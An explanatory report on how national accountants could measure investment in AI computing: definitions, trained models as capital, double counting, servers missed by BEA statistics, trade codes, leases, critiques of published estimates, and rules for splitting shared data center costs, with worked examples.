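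Investment in chips that a cloud provider designs itself is hard to compare with investment in purchased chips because their prices differ. Suppose a provider needs 500,000 accelerators. It can buy them for 30,000 dollars each, or spend 1 billion dollars designing an equally capable chip and pay a manufacturer 8,000 dollars for each one. Buying them adds 15 billion dollars to equipment investment. Using its own design adds 4 billion for the chips and 1 billion for the design, which the United Nations draft allows countries to record as either equipment or research. The same computing capacity can therefore add 15, 5 or 4 billion dollars to an equipment total. A country whose providers switch to their own chips could report falling AI investment while its computing capacity grows.

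It is unclear whether "whatever a company installs to run them" includes the power plant. If the plant would not exist without the campus, the asset definition arguably covers it, but then it might also cover the pipeline that feeds the plant. The investor definition is no better, because it includes the plant if the AI firm builds it but not if a utility builds the same plant and sells the firm electricity. An agency would do better to stop counting at the edge of the data center and list dedicated power plants separately, because they are investment for AI but not computing equipment.

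A cluster that switches from AI to mixed work is a problem only for the use definition, because national accounts record an investment once, when the owner acquires the asset. A $500 million cluster that does only AI for three years and then spends 40 percent of its time on AI for two more has a lifetime AI share of (3 × 100 + 2 × 40) / 5 = 76 percent, which would make $380 million of its price AI investment. Nobody knows that share in the first year, when the agency has to publish. A practical solution is to count the full $500 million at first and correct the capital stock later. If the cluster loses a fifth of its original value each year, it is worth $200 million when its use changes, and the agency would then move 60 percent of that, or $120 million, out of the AI part of the stock.

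When a lab rents computers abroad, the contract determines which country records the investment. The UN draft assigns investment in computers to the economy of their owner. If a US lab rents accelerators by the hour from a Norwegian company, Norway records the investment and the United States records an import of services. But if the lab has a long-term contract for dedicated servers and bears the operating risk, the draft treats the contract as a financial lease and the lab as the economic owner. The servers then count as US investment even though they are in Norway. In either case, the investment figures don't measure how much computing American labs use.

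Another problem with the investor definition is that official statistics do not identify AI firms. Agencies classify businesses by their main activity, and the Intersecretariat Working Group saw no urgent need for a separate AI industry category because it regarded AI as more of a new product line than a new line of business. The 2022 US industry classification includes AI research only as an example within a broad research category. In the 2022 consultation, a British respondent said that this lack of a separate category made official statistics unusable for analysing the AI sector. An agency would have to compile its own list of AI firms manually. Including Amazon would count its warehouses and delivery vans as AI investment, but leaving it out would miss one of the largest buyers of accelerators.

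The use definition comes closest to what people mean when they ask how much a country invests in AI computing. But to apply it, an agency would need data from inside companies and would have to decide what counts as AI work. The asset definition is cruder but more practical, because a seller or a buyer can identify an accelerator. Its main errors are that it includes accelerators that do other work and misses AI that runs on ordinary servers. An agency could start with the asset definition and correct for use as data arrive.

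### Trained models

A trained model is a large file of numbers that a program uses to turn a question into an answer. A company produces it by running accelerators for weeks or months, and can then use it as often as it likes. The model therefore looks like own-account investment.

National accountants could classify the training of an AI model as either own-account software or research and development. Training looks like own-account software because a company uses the finished model to serve customers, as it uses any other program. But the SNA defines research as systematic creative work that adds to the stock of knowledge and uses that knowledge to devise new applications. Labs use much of their computing for experiments whose results nobody can predict, which fits this definition well. In their telecommunications example, Highfill and colleagues divide the work between the two categories.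 Under the 2025 SNA, the finished model would appear in the AI line within software.

The choice between classifying spending as research or as own-account software matters in the United States because BEA's surveys of research spending should capture at least some of the cost of computing time. Its head-count method for own-account software would not distinguish a small team that used an enormous amount of computing time from any other small team.

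In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) propose treating training as investment in "model capital" and suggest that statistical agencies may eventually want a separate category for it. They estimate that US spending on computing for AI training and research was about $110 billion in 2025, or roughly 15 percent of what US businesses invested in software that year. They assume this is half of all AI computing spending, because little data exists on how companies divide their computing between training and inference. The estimate would be about $66 billion if training's share were 30 percent and about $153 billion if it were 70 percent.

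A lab may spend heavily on collecting and labelling text or images before training starts. The Intersecretariat Working Group recommends counting that cost under data, not in the model's value, to avoid recording it twice. United Nations guidance on measuring data applies the same rule to everything else that a company makes for itself. The draft chapter allows an exception when a lab assembles a database solely to make one AI program and cannot use it again. Ten of the 48 respondents to the 2022 consultation opposed separating training data, mostly because they thought it would be too difficult.

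It is also unclear how long a model lasts. The UN draft suggests a long service life for AI programs that learn while in use, since they can improve with experience. This fits a system that learns the tastes of a shop's customers, but it fits large language models poorly because developers replace them often. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of AI output of a given quality falls by about 94 percent a year. Part of the drop comes from cheaper computing, but the drop suggests that an old model soon loses most of its earning power. Some models may not last the year that the SNA requires of a fixed asset.

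### Servers and the models they produce

Suppose a lab buys servers for $100 million and uses them only to train models. The servers wear out evenly over five years, so they depreciate by $20 million a year. The lab also spends $30 million a year on staff and $5 million a year on electricity, so the models it produces each year cost 20 + 30 + 5 = $55 million.

| Million dollars | Year 1 | Years 1–5 |
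|---|---|---|
| Servers bought | 100 | 100 |
| Models produced, at cost | 55 | 275 |
| Gross investment | 155 | 375 |
| Less depreciation of servers | −20 | −100 |
| Investment after server depreciation | 135 | 275 |
| What the lab paid out | 135 | 275 |

Gross investment counts the servers' cost twice over the five years, once when the lab buys them and again, 20 million at a time, in the value of the models. This happens because gross figures don't subtract the capital that wears out in production. A builder's crane and the offices built with it are counted the same way.

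Net investment subtracts depreciation, which removes the double counting. After five years the servers are worth nothing, and their 100 million dollars remains only in the recorded value of the models. The table leaves out the models' own depreciation, which lowers net investment further. Subtracting depreciation removes the double counting only if the server depreciation included in the models' value equals the depreciation that the agency records for the servers. The two amounts would differ if the agency estimated the models' value from programmers' pay.

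The 2025 SNA makes the net figures more important. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts* (2023), net domestic product will be the conceptually preferred measure of growth, alongside GDP. The new standard also recommends that every cost-based value include a return on the capital used. A 5 percent return would add at most 5 million dollars to the value of the first year's models. This does not double-count the servers' price, because the return is income the lab earns by producing the models.

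Company figures are not corrected in this way. An analyst who adds the lab's capital spending to its training budgets over the five years gets 375 million dollars, although the lab paid out only 275 million. The sum is about right as an estimate of gross investment, but it overstates the money spent on AI by 100 million dollars.

Double counting is harder to see when a cloud provider owns the servers. The provider reports $100 million of capital spending, and the lab reports a cloud bill that covers the servers' depreciation, power and the provider's profit. To estimate total spending, the analyst should start with the provider's capital spending and add only the parts of the lab's training budget that don't pay for the machines, mainly staff, data and power.

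The same applies to the $110 billion from Korinek and McKelvey. They value computing time at the chips' hourly rental price, which has to cover the chips' purchase cost over their working lives. Adding their figure to the $271 billion that US businesses invested in computers in 2025 counts some of the same accelerators twice. An agency can avoid this by limiting AI computing investment to equipment and structures and reporting trained models alongside it, with server depreciation shown as a separate part of the models' cost.

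## Computing investment that current records miss or misplace

Even with an agreed definition of which purchases to count, BEA's methods would miss some of them. Some servers never go through a sale that BEA treats as investment, and others cross the US border several times under different product codes. Company reports can include spending that BEA misses, but they also include spending on warehouses, land and foreign data centers.

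### Servers that nobody sells

After 2010, cloud companies reported steep rises in capital spending, while official US investment in information technology (IT) equipment barely grew. Byrne, Corrado and Sichel (2017) suggested in *Own-Account IT Equipment Investment* that the official figures left out machines the companies had built for themselves. Google and Facebook were designing their own servers by then. Industry contacts told the economists that large cloud providers commonly hired contract manufacturers to make the hardware and then added essential software themselves.

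The contract manufacturer's output then counts as electronic components, such as circuit boards. BEA's supply and use tables treat components as intermediate inputs because most buyers build them into products for sale. But a cloud provider keeps the server instead of selling it, so the components never enter GDP through a final sale.

In the same tables, IT service industries, which include software, telecommunications and hosting, used $58 billion of electronics as intermediate inputs in 2015, roughly double the 2007 amount, but sold no finished electronics. Byrne and colleagues valued the equipment these firms built for themselves at the cost of its components. On that basis, IT equipment investment rose by $18 billion between 2007 and 2015 instead of falling by $13 billion, and GDP in 2015 was 0.3 percent higher. *The Rise of Cloud Computing*, a longer study by the same three economists,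 puts the effect on GDP growth at only 0.03 percentage points a year.

Byrne and colleagues considered their $58 billion estimate conservative because it leaves out the value that assembly and software add. A personal computer, for example, sells for about four times the cost of its electronic parts. But the estimate may already be too high. Major US IT service companies spent only about $100 billion on all capital worldwide in 2016, including buildings, and some of the components may have gone into repairs. Telecommunications companies' component purchases also grew faster than cloud companies' did, even though their capital spending grew more slowly. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of telling the two industries' buildings apart.

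The US accounts are supposed to include equipment that a business makes for itself. In its 2025 summary of methods, BEA describes an own-account estimate for software, based on employment data, but none for servers. BEA listed no change to this in its preview of the 2026 update, which mainly improved price indexes for consumer spending.

The entry for computers in the 2025 summary is harder to interpret. BEA uses the Census Bureau's survey of service industries for older years, and manufacturers' shipments, a production index and trade data for the two most recent years. Service companies don't normally manufacture computers, so the survey may help BEA estimate the machines these companies build or commission. If so, any correction would reach the figures late, and the latest years of a boom would be the least complete.

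The size of the gap today depends on who finishes assembling the servers. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, distinguish companies such as Dell, which sell servers under their own brand, from companies such as Quanta and Foxconn, which build them to a customer's order. If Quanta ships a finished server to a US data center, the import record shows a computer, and BEA can count it as investment. If Quanta ships boards and the cloud provider finishes the server, BEA may count the boards as intermediate inputs.

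The mistake would lower GDP even when the boards come from abroad. Suppose that $200 million of the accelerator hardware for the hypothetical $1 billion campus arrives as boards, and BEA treats them as intermediate inputs. Recorded investment rises by $800 million instead of $1 billion, but imports still rise by $850 million:

change in GDP = 800 − 850 = −50

The correct change is +150, so GDP is too low by the full $200 million, although no American worker made the boards.

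### Chips, parts and servers at the border

BEA relies heavily on import records, so its estimates depend on how customs codes classify hardware. In the system most countries use, one six-digit code covers processors, from a phone's chip to an unmounted accelerator. Another code covers computer parts, from a laptop's casing to a board full of accelerators.

Some published totals combine data center equipment with other goods. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, used the trade category "computers, peripherals, and parts" to estimate how much the AI boom adds to US growth. They left out communication equipment, which includes data center networking equipment, because that category also includes mobile phones and broadcasting equipment.

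Hardware can also change category as it moves between countries. Many accelerators arrive in the United States from Asia, go to Mexico for assembly into servers, and return at a much higher price, according to Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026). Annual US imports of computers and peripherals rose from around $150 billion before 2024 to nearly $600 billion in 2026. Exports rose from about $50 billion in 2023 to more than $150 billion, mostly because of foreign-made goods passing through the country.

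In a simplified example, a shipment enters the country as chips worth $30 million and leaves for Mexico as computer parts at the same price. It then returns inside servers worth $40 million.

| Million dollars | Imports | Exports | Imports less exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Computers and parts | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 40 |

The US buyer has $40 million of servers, but an analyst who subtracts computer exports from computer imports would find only $10 million, and might mistake the other $30 million for chips that US factories built into their own products. Counting gross imports gives $70 million, which is too high. BEA works with more detailed categories than these and may avoid the error, but anyone who relies on the published totals can't easily do so.

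### Rented data centers

The national accounts normally assign investment to the owner, so total investment is the same whether a technology company builds a data center or rents one. If a property company puts up the $150 million building on the hypothetical campus and a cloud provider fills it with $850 million of equipment, the accounts still show $1 billion. But the cloud provider reports only $850 million of capital spending, and investment figures by industry would count the building under real estate.

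If the provider rents the servers too, from a specialist such as CoreWeave, it reports no capital spending on the campus. Soto and colleagues warn that hyperscalers are leasing more of their capacity, so their capital spending could increasingly understate the total spent on AI infrastructure. The investor definition also understates this total if its list of AI firms leaves out the companies they lease from.

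Finance leases are long contracts that work much like buying in instalments. US accounting rules require the tenant to put the asset on its own balance sheet, but the tenant's cash flow statement shows the payments as repayment of debt. A measure based on purchases of property and equipment, like the one Soto and colleagues use, therefore leaves out servers acquired this way. Some companies include finance leases in the capital spending they announce and others don't, so their headline figures are not always comparable.

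Leasing can also cause double counting. If a tenant's total includes finance leases, adding the landlord's construction spending may count the same building twice.

### From company reports to the national accounts

*More of the Same* (2026), by the asset manager First Trust, cites projections that hyperscalers' capital spending will reach almost $700 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's figures put US investment in computing equipment by all private businesses at about $400 billion a year. Much of the difference comes from what each total covers.

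The table shows how to calculate a company's investment in US data centers from its report. The company and all the amounts are hypothetical.

| Step | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Purchases of property and equipment | 100 |
| Less spending outside the United States | −30 |
| Less land and existing buildings | −4 |
| Less new warehouses, offices and vehicles | −16 |
| Plus US servers under new finance leases | +8 |
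| Plus US servers delivered this year but paid for next year | +5 |
| Less US servers delivered last year but paid for this year | −3 |
| New US data centers and their equipment | 60 |

Foreign spending is probably the largest item for most hyperscalers. Carpinelli and colleagues cite estimates that roughly half of the world's data center capacity is in the United States. The other half includes Chinese companies' data centers in China, so American companies probably have more than half of their own capacity in the United States.

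Land doesn't count as fixed investment because nobody produces it. An existing building already counted when its first owner built it. Google's capital spending jumped in 2010 when it paid $1.9 billion for an office building in Manhattan, but the purchase added no office space to the country's stock. Telecommunications companies' capital spending can also include rights to use parts of the radio spectrum.

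New warehouses and delivery vans count as investment, but under other categories. This matters most for Amazon, the largest spender. According to Soto and colleagues, servers and networking equipment made up only about one third of its gross property and equipment at the end of 2025. The rest included warehouses and other logistics assets.

Servers and networking make up a third of the property and equipment Amazon owns, but probably more than a third of its current capital spending, because servers are retired sooner than buildings. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on servers, which it retires after five years, and $10 billion on buildings, which it keeps for 25. Eventually it will own $50 billion of servers and $250 billion of buildings at their original cost. Servers are then half of its spending but only a sixth of what it owns.

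BEA and company cash flow statements also record investment at different times. BEA counts a building gradually as work proceeds, and its equipment estimates follow shipments and imports. A cash flow statement shows a purchase when the company pays. If a server arrives in December and the company pays in February, the two sources record it in different years.

Even if official statistics matched each company's spending perfectly, total investment wouldn't follow hyperscalers' spending. When a bank closes its server room and rents computers from Amazon, Amazon invests more and the bank invests less. Sales of servers to US companies fell by an average of 11 percent a year between 2004 and 2016, according to figures in *The Rise of Cloud Computing*. Shared servers can also sit idle less often, so the country needs fewer of them for the same work. Some of the gap that Byrne and colleagues investigated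 may therefore have been a real slowdown in equipment purchases.

### Data center buildings

Data center buildings are easier to find in official figures than the machines inside them. The Census Bureau's survey of the value of construction work includes a monthly estimate of private spending on data center construction. The estimate counts work, including materials, in the month it is done rather than when the building opens. In mid-2026, this spending was 23 percent higher than a year earlier, according to First Trust.

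The construction survey excludes the "cost and installation of production machinery", which should keep servers out of the series. On the hypothetical campus, the survey would capture at most the $150 million for the building and power equipment, or 15 percent of the total. A power plant built for the campus would probably fall under power construction instead. Soto and colleagues include power facilities in their growth estimate, but that category also covers electrical work for factories and other users unrelated to AI.

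Soto and colleagues treat the series as an early sign of demand for computers, since companies finish a building before they fill it. The series is a poor guide to how much they will spend on computers, because an accelerator server costs far more than the floor space it occupies. It also can't show whether a building will house AI or ordinary cloud servers.

BEA classifies data centers as office buildings. Until 2025, its published detail combined them with ordinary offices, so a boom in data centers could hide a slump in office towers. In its September 2025 annual update, BEA (2025) split the category into "data centers" and "general, financial, and other" offices. It also changed how it adjusts data centers for inflation, replacing the price index for new office buildings with one that gives equal weight to the indexes for industrial buildings and warehouses.

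The same BEA update that gave users a clearer view of the buildings also discontinued two detailed tables. One covered final sales of domestic computers, and the other showed how much final sales of computers, software and communication equipment contributed to GDP growth.

### Goldman Sachs and the missing $115 billion

In September 2025, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had added $160 billion to "true GDP" since 2022, or about 0.7 percent, and that official figures had captured only $45 billion of it, missing $115 billion. In *AI has added $160 billion to 'true GDP' since 2022*, Lichtenberg (2025) reports that they started with the rise in companies' AI infrastructure revenue, then removed the effects of higher prices, foreign sales of equipment made abroad, and imported inputs.

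Goldman's economists blamed BEA's treatment of semiconductors as intermediate inputs, which enter GDP only when someone buys a finished product such as a laptop, according to an excerpt of their note in Hargreaves Lansdown's *AI's economic boost isn't showing up in GDP*.

This treatment usually misses no investment, because the price of the finished product includes its chips. When Microsoft buys a server from Dell, BEA counts the full price as investment, accelerators included. Official investment in computers rose from $160 billion in 2022 to $271 billion in 2025, according to FRED, so BEA was clearly recording a lot of new hardware. Goldman's $45 billion figure is much smaller because imports offset most of the investment.

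Chips are missing from the investment figures only if the company that will use them buys them separately and BEA doesn't count the machine it builds with them. Byrne and colleagues identified this problem in 2017. An earlier Goldman note gives some idea of its size. According to the passage Slashdot quoted, BEA's methods might understate the effect of AI investment on GDP by around $100 billion. The note put the rise in US semiconductor supply since 2022 at just over $35 billion. Some of those chips must have gone into cars, phones and finished servers, which BEA counts normally.

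Much of the other $65 billion or so presumably came from cloud services, which Slashdot's excerpt also mentions. BEA mostly treats these services as intermediate inputs, even when a lab uses them to train a model. Counting the model as investment would raise GDP, but the servers used to train it already count as investment when the cloud provider buys them. Goldman's $115 billion therefore probably greatly overstates the missing computing equipment.

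Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* estimates a smaller gap. It finds that AI investment added 0.4 percentage points to US growth in 2025 by the official figures, and would have added 0.6 if BEA had measured IT equipment fully. The difference is roughly $60 billion in a $30 trillion economy, but Morningstar doesn't explain how it calculated the higher figure.

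Epoch AI found another reason GDP understates the AI boom. Nvidia designs its accelerators in the United States, but foreign contractors make them, and Nvidia often sells them to server manufacturers abroad. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia pays contractors $10,000 to make a chip and sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. A US data center then pays $50,000 for the chip inside a server.

The accounts correctly add $50,000 of investment and subtract $50,000 of imports. They should also add $30,000 of exports for Nvidia's contribution, but the chip never left the United States, so customs has no export to record. The accounts show no net gain for the US economy, although an American company earned $30,000.

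When Epoch AI asked about this, BEA replied that customs documents lack the information it would need, because "the goods do not cross the US border". Epoch AI used Nvidia's US operating income, which averaged about $30 billion a quarter in 2025, as a rough measure of the missing amount. It concluded that official estimates of US growth had been about 0.3 percentage points too low over the previous year. The estimate is approximate, partly because some chips may enter the country at cost, without Nvidia's margin.

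Nvidia's earnings appear in the income-based measure of GDP. But that measure was 0.9 percent below the spending-based one in the first quarter of 2026, so other errors are large enough to hide the effect of those earnings.

Part of Goldman's gap may come from the same source, since its economists started with company revenue, including Nvidia's. Correcting this error would raise exports but would not change computing investment, which already includes the full $50,000. International guidelines call for counting such sales as exports. BEA said in 2014 that it had no plans to do so in its core accounts, because the data were hard to collect and critics objected to counting goods made overseas as US exports.

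## Rules for splitting equipment that serves both AI and ordinary cloud work

When a provider runs a language model and a bank's database in the same building, they share a roof, a power connection and a network. To publish a figure for AI, a statistician has to divide these shared costs. Accountants call this cost allocation and do it whenever one factory makes two products. They trace what they can to a single product and divide the rest by a stated rule.

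No agreed rule exists for splitting equipment between AI and ordinary cloud work. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), economists have to infer AI spending from several sources, each with its own problems of attribution and scope, and hyperscalers' capital spending has become one of the main proxies. Some estimates imply a rule. Epoch AI counts computer spending above its earlier trend as AI spending, which in effect assigns everything below the trend to other work. Hyperscalers could settle much of the question by publishing their AI and ordinary capacity separately, but none seems to do so.

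Research statistics offer the closest precedent, because companies often use the same computer for research and for other work. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* tells statisticians to use the research share of an asset if the company knows it at the time of purchase. If the company doesn't know and no single activity predominates, the OECD recommends splitting the cost using whatever proportion is available, such as researchers' share of the asset's users, or research's share of its running time or floor space.

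The OECD's guidance allows the cost of shared equipment to be split by number of users or by running time, and the choice can change the result a lot. Suppose a company buys a computer for $2 million, and 30 of its 50 users are researchers. Splitting the cost by users gives $1.2 million of research investment. If the researchers take up only 40 percent of the running time, splitting it by time gives $800,000.

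### Five rules

In the formulas below, A is the cost of a site's accelerator servers, O is the cost of its ordinary servers, and S is the cost of everything they share, such as the building, power equipment, storage and network.

A primary-purpose rule assigns the whole site to its main activity:

AI investment = A + O + S if AI is the main activity, and 0 if it isn't

The agency needs only one answer for each site, and the operator can give it. The OECD's advice on research implies a similar rule, since it recommends dividing the cost only when no activity predominates.

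A hardware-type rule counts accelerator servers and nothing else:

AI investment = A

An agency could check the operator's asset register, which lists these machines, against the sales records of server makers and chip designers. Highfill and colleagues mention two outside sources on sales: a tracker of AI infrastructure revenue sold by the data company IDC, and the annual reports of chip companies such as Nvidia. They warn that the detail in such reports changes from year to year.

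The United Nations warns in its draft chapter on consumption for the 2025 SNA that a product's type does not always show its purpose. A farming household may eat its corn, feed it to animals or plant it as seed. Accelerators are much more specialised than corn, so the hardware-type rule works better for them.

The third rule also starts from accelerators, but gives AI a proportional part of the shared costs:

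AI investment = A + S × A / (A + O)

To split shared equipment, the agency also needs the cost of the ordinary servers and the building at the same site. The operator has these figures, but if it rents the building, the landlord has some of them.

A measured-use rule replaces the type of machine with the work it does. If p is the AI share of accelerator time and q is the AI share of ordinary server time:

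AI equipment = p × A + q × O

AI investment = AI equipment + S × AI equipment / (A + O)

An agency could split shared equipment between AI and ordinary cloud work using the operator's logs from the software that assigns work to machines. It could count accelerator-hours, server-hours or electricity. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has used a similar approach for cars in its travel and tourism accounts, because people use the same car for commuting and holidays. In a June 2007 article, BEA defined leisure trips as journeys of at least 50 miles from home, one way, for purposes such as sightseeing, entertainment or shopping. An expanded version of the accounts treated owned and leased vehicles alike, since people use them in almost the same way. An agency that measures computing should also treat owned and leased servers alike. Otherwise its AI total would change whenever a provider leased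 servers instead of buying them.

Logs don't always show what rented equipment is used for, because a provider can bill for hours on bare accelerators without knowing whether the customer is training a model or rendering a film. The OECD strongly recommends collecting research data from the organisation that does the research, because it knows best whether the money went on research. Likewise, the customer knows what rented machines are used for. An agency could ask providers to report use for the AI services they run themselves, and classify the machines they rent out by type.

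AI companies also count tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes converting these counts into a common unit and publishing them by industry and region. The counts would show how heavily customers use AI, but they are a poor basis for dividing equipment costs. A large model takes more machine time per token than a small one, and a lab's own training runs and experiments don't appear on any customer's bill.

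The last rule divides the whole cost by income:

AI investment = (A + O + S) × AI revenue / total revenue

Splitting a site's cost by each service's share of revenue should be a last resort because the method has serious faults. The provider's billing department holds the revenue records, and published accounts rarely show revenue for a single site. The split also changes with prices. Suppose a site that cost $1 billion earns $60 million a year from AI services and $40 million from other services. The rule assigns $600 million of the cost to AI. If competition halves the price of AI services and customers buy the same number of hours, AI's share of revenue falls to 30/70, or 43 percent, and measured AI investment falls to $429 million, although the same machines are doing the same work. The rule also leaves out computing that a provider does for itself, such as training its own models, because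 that work earns no revenue directly.

### The campus under four of the rules

The hypothetical $1 billion campus has $600 million of accelerator servers, $150 million of ordinary servers and $250 million of shared costs. Suppose AI is its main activity and takes up 80 percent of accelerator time and 20 percent of ordinary server time, up from the 10 percent of ordinary server time assumed in the earlier example of the use definition. The table shows the part of each cost that counts as AI, in millions of dollars. It leaves out the revenue rule because the campus has no billing records.

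| Rule | Accelerator servers | Ordinary servers | Shared costs | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary purpose | 600 | 150 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Hardware type | 600 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Hardware type plus shared costs | 600 | 0 | 200 | 800 |
| Measured use | 480 | 30 | 170 | 680 |

Under the third rule, accelerators make up 600/750, or 80 percent, of server cost, and 80 percent of 250 is 200. Under measured use, AI equipment is 0.80 × 600 + 0.20 × 150 = 510. That is 68 percent of server cost, and 68 percent of 250 is 170.

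The largest estimate is two thirds higher than the smallest. On this campus, the treatment of shared costs affects the estimate more than what the machines do. Including shared costs adds 200 to the hardware figure. Splitting the equipment by measured use instead of machine type then lowers the total by 120, with 120 less for accelerators, 30 more for ordinary servers and 30 less for shared costs.

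The rules also differ in how much their estimates change from year to year. If AI's share of accelerator time falls to 70 percent and its share of ordinary server time rises to 30 percent, the measured-use estimate falls from $680 million to $620 million, while both hardware estimates stay the same. The primary-purpose estimate stays at $1 billion unless AI drops below half of the site's activity, in which case it falls to zero.

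Errors from the primary-purpose rule may partly cancel across a whole country. Suppose a second campus of the same size has $300 million of AI investment based on measured use. The primary-purpose rule counts all of the first campus and none of the second, for a total of $1 billion, compared with $980 million based on measured use. But if every campus resembles the first, the rule overstates AI investment by 47 percent.

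Hardware figures are stable when operators move work around, but not when prices change. If the accelerator servers had cost twice as much, they would have made up 89 percent of server cost instead of 80 percent, and AI's part of the shared costs would have risen from $200 million to $222 million for the same building. This could happen in practice. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that prices have risen for memory chips and other direct inputs to data centers.

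Measured use can also give the wrong split if the hours of all machines are added together. Suppose the campus has 1,500 accelerator servers at $400,000 each, used 80 percent for AI, and 15,000 ordinary servers at $10,000 each, used 20 percent for AI. AI then accounts for 0.80 × 1,500 + 0.20 × 15,000 = 4,200 of 16,500 servers' worth of time, or 25 percent. Applying that share to the whole campus would assign only about $255 million to AI, because an hour on an ordinary server counts as much as an hour on a machine that costs 40 times as much. The formula avoids this by applying each share to the cost of its own type of machine.

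### Shared costs

Statisticians can reduce the costs they have to split by tracing more equipment to a single use. If $60 million of the campus's storage and networking equipment only connects accelerators to each other, it belongs with the accelerators. That leaves $190 million in shared costs. The third rule assigns 80 percent of this, or $152 million, to AI, for a total of 600 + 60 + 152 = $812 million instead of $800 million. The OECD encourages similar tracing for research, because companies often buy laboratory equipment as part of a new building and don't record it separately. A data center's cooling and power equipment can be included in the building's cost in the same way.

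Some costs are shared no matter how carefully an operator keeps its books. For example, an operator might spend $150 million on a joint building when separate buildings would have cost $130 million for AI and $50 million for ordinary servers, a saving of $30 million. AI's share should be at least $100 million, which is what it added to the cost of the ordinary building, and at most $130 million, which is what it would have cost alone. Any figure in that range is defensible. Splitting the saving equally gives AI $115 million, and dividing the joint cost in proportion to server cost gives it $120 million.

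Electricity may be a better basis for dividing the building's cost, since much of that cost goes into supplying power and removing heat. If the accelerator servers draw two thirds of the electricity, and a server's power draw doesn't depend on its work, the AI share of electricity is 0.80 × 2/3 + 0.20 × 1/3 = 60 percent. If the agency uses this share for all the shared costs, it assigns $150 million of them to AI instead of $170 million, and the measured-use total falls from $680 million to $660 million. This 3 percent difference is tolerable, and it matters more here that the agency applies a rule consistently than that the rule is perfect.

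The OECD notes that statistics often leave out the research share of a new mixed-use building because it is often hard to quantify. An AI investment figure that left out the AI share of such buildings would miss the costs that connect AI investment to construction and power demand.

### Idle machines

The 80 percent for accelerators on the campus is a share of the time when they are busy. Suppose that they spend 56 percent of all hours on AI and 14 percent on other work, and sit idle for the other 30 percent. An agency could treat the idle time in at least three ways:

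| Treatment of idle time | AI share | AI part of the $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| Divide it in the same proportion as busy time | 80 percent | 480 |
| Leave it out of both AI and other work | 56 percent | 336 |
| Assign it all to AI | 86 percent | 516 |

Leaving out idle time would have the odd effect of counting $180 million of accelerators as neither AI nor ordinary cloud computing. Assigning all idle time to AI makes sense if the provider keeps spare machines for surges in demand for its chatbot. The OECD has a similar rule for government research facilities that scientists use only a couple of times a year. The owner may count the cost of keeping such a facility ready as research spending, provided that users' fees don't cover it. But that rule applies to facilities that do only research, so the purpose of the idle time is clear. When an operator can't say what its spare machines are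 for, dividing idle time in the same proportions as busy time is more neutral.

Billing records can count equipment as in use when electricity readings suggest it was idle. If a customer reserves a thousand accelerators for a month but runs them for a week, the bill shows a month of use, while the electricity meter shows something closer to a week. The reservation is the better guide to investment, because the provider had to own the machines for the whole month. The meter is the better guide to how much computing the customer did.

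### AI inside ordinary services

A search engine may use several kinds of computing to answer one question. Ordinary servers find the relevant pages, accelerators run a language model that summarises them, and other ordinary servers use machine learning to choose the advertisements. Any definition of AI includes the summary, but only the broader official definitions include the choice of advertisements.

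The choice of which programs count as AI affects splits based on measured use far more than splits based on hardware. If counting recommendation and advertising systems raises the AI share of ordinary server time on the campus from 20 to 60 percent, AI equipment rises from $510 million to $570 million, and the total with shared costs rises from $680 million to $760 million. Two operators with identical machines could report figures that far apart because their engineers labelled the same work differently. A workable rule would have to name the programs that count. For example, it could count only the time machines spend training or running a model, and exclude the ordinary software that calls the model.

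Revenue is even harder to divide when AI comes as part of another product. Brookings notes that companies add generative AI to existing software without changing its price. If an office suite still costs $20 a month after it gains an AI assistant, the AI revenue could be counted as nothing, the full $20, or whatever competitors charge for a similar assistant. Machine time is easier to divide. If serving each subscriber takes $8 of computing a month, and $3 of that is for the assistant, then 37.5 percent of the computing is AI, whatever the subscription price.

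### Intended use and actual use

The agency records the investment before it knows how the machines will be used. It could split the spending according to the buyer's plans, or revise the figure once it knows how the machines were used.

The United Nations draft covers a similar case, a car that serves both a household's taxi business and the family. The accounts divide the price between investment and consumption according to how the owner uses the car at the time of purchase. A $30,000 car used as a taxi 60 percent of the time adds $18,000 to investment and $12,000 to consumption. If the owner later uses it more as a taxi, the accounts record the change as negative consumption and positive investment. A rise from 60 to 80 percent when the car is worth $20,000 would move $4,000 from consumption to investment.

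If a company sells a machine that it bought for research, or moves it to other work, the OECD recommends that statisticians leave the research spending figures unchanged, both for the current year and for the year of purchase. Subtracting the machine from current research spending can make the total negative, and revising old figures is "difficult and confusing".

The OECD's approach suits AI servers better. When a family car becomes a taxi, its value moves from consumption to investment, so the accounts have to record the change somewhere in GDP. A server that switches from AI to web hosting is investment either way, and its owner hasn't bought or sold anything.

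Agencies can handle this by keeping the yearly flow of investment separate from the stock of equipment:

AI stock at end of year = AI stock at start − depreciation + new AI investment + net transfers from other uses

Net transfers are negative when machines leave AI work, and the stock of ordinary cloud equipment changes by the same amount in the other direction. When the $500 million cluster in the discussion of definitions moved to mixed use, $120 million left the AI stock. Suppose the AI stock starts that year at $600 million and depreciates by $150 million, and companies buy $100 million of new AI servers. The stock ends the year at 600 − 150 + 100 − 120 = $430 million. Subtracting the transfer from investment instead would give AI investment of −$20 million, even though companies bought $100 million of new AI equipment.

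The international standard already records transactions in assets such as machines and buildings in its capital account and other changes in the volume of assets in a different account, as the United Nations explains in its draft chapter on the capital account. A transfer of equipment from AI to ordinary work fits more naturally in the second account.

Intended use is a reasonable basis for splitting each year's investment, because companies are building ahead of demand. Carollo and colleagues attribute the rise in data center investment to current and expected demand for AI services, and find that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. If a provider fills a new hall with accelerators for customers who arrive a year later, a split based on the first year's usage logs would understate the AI share of the investment.

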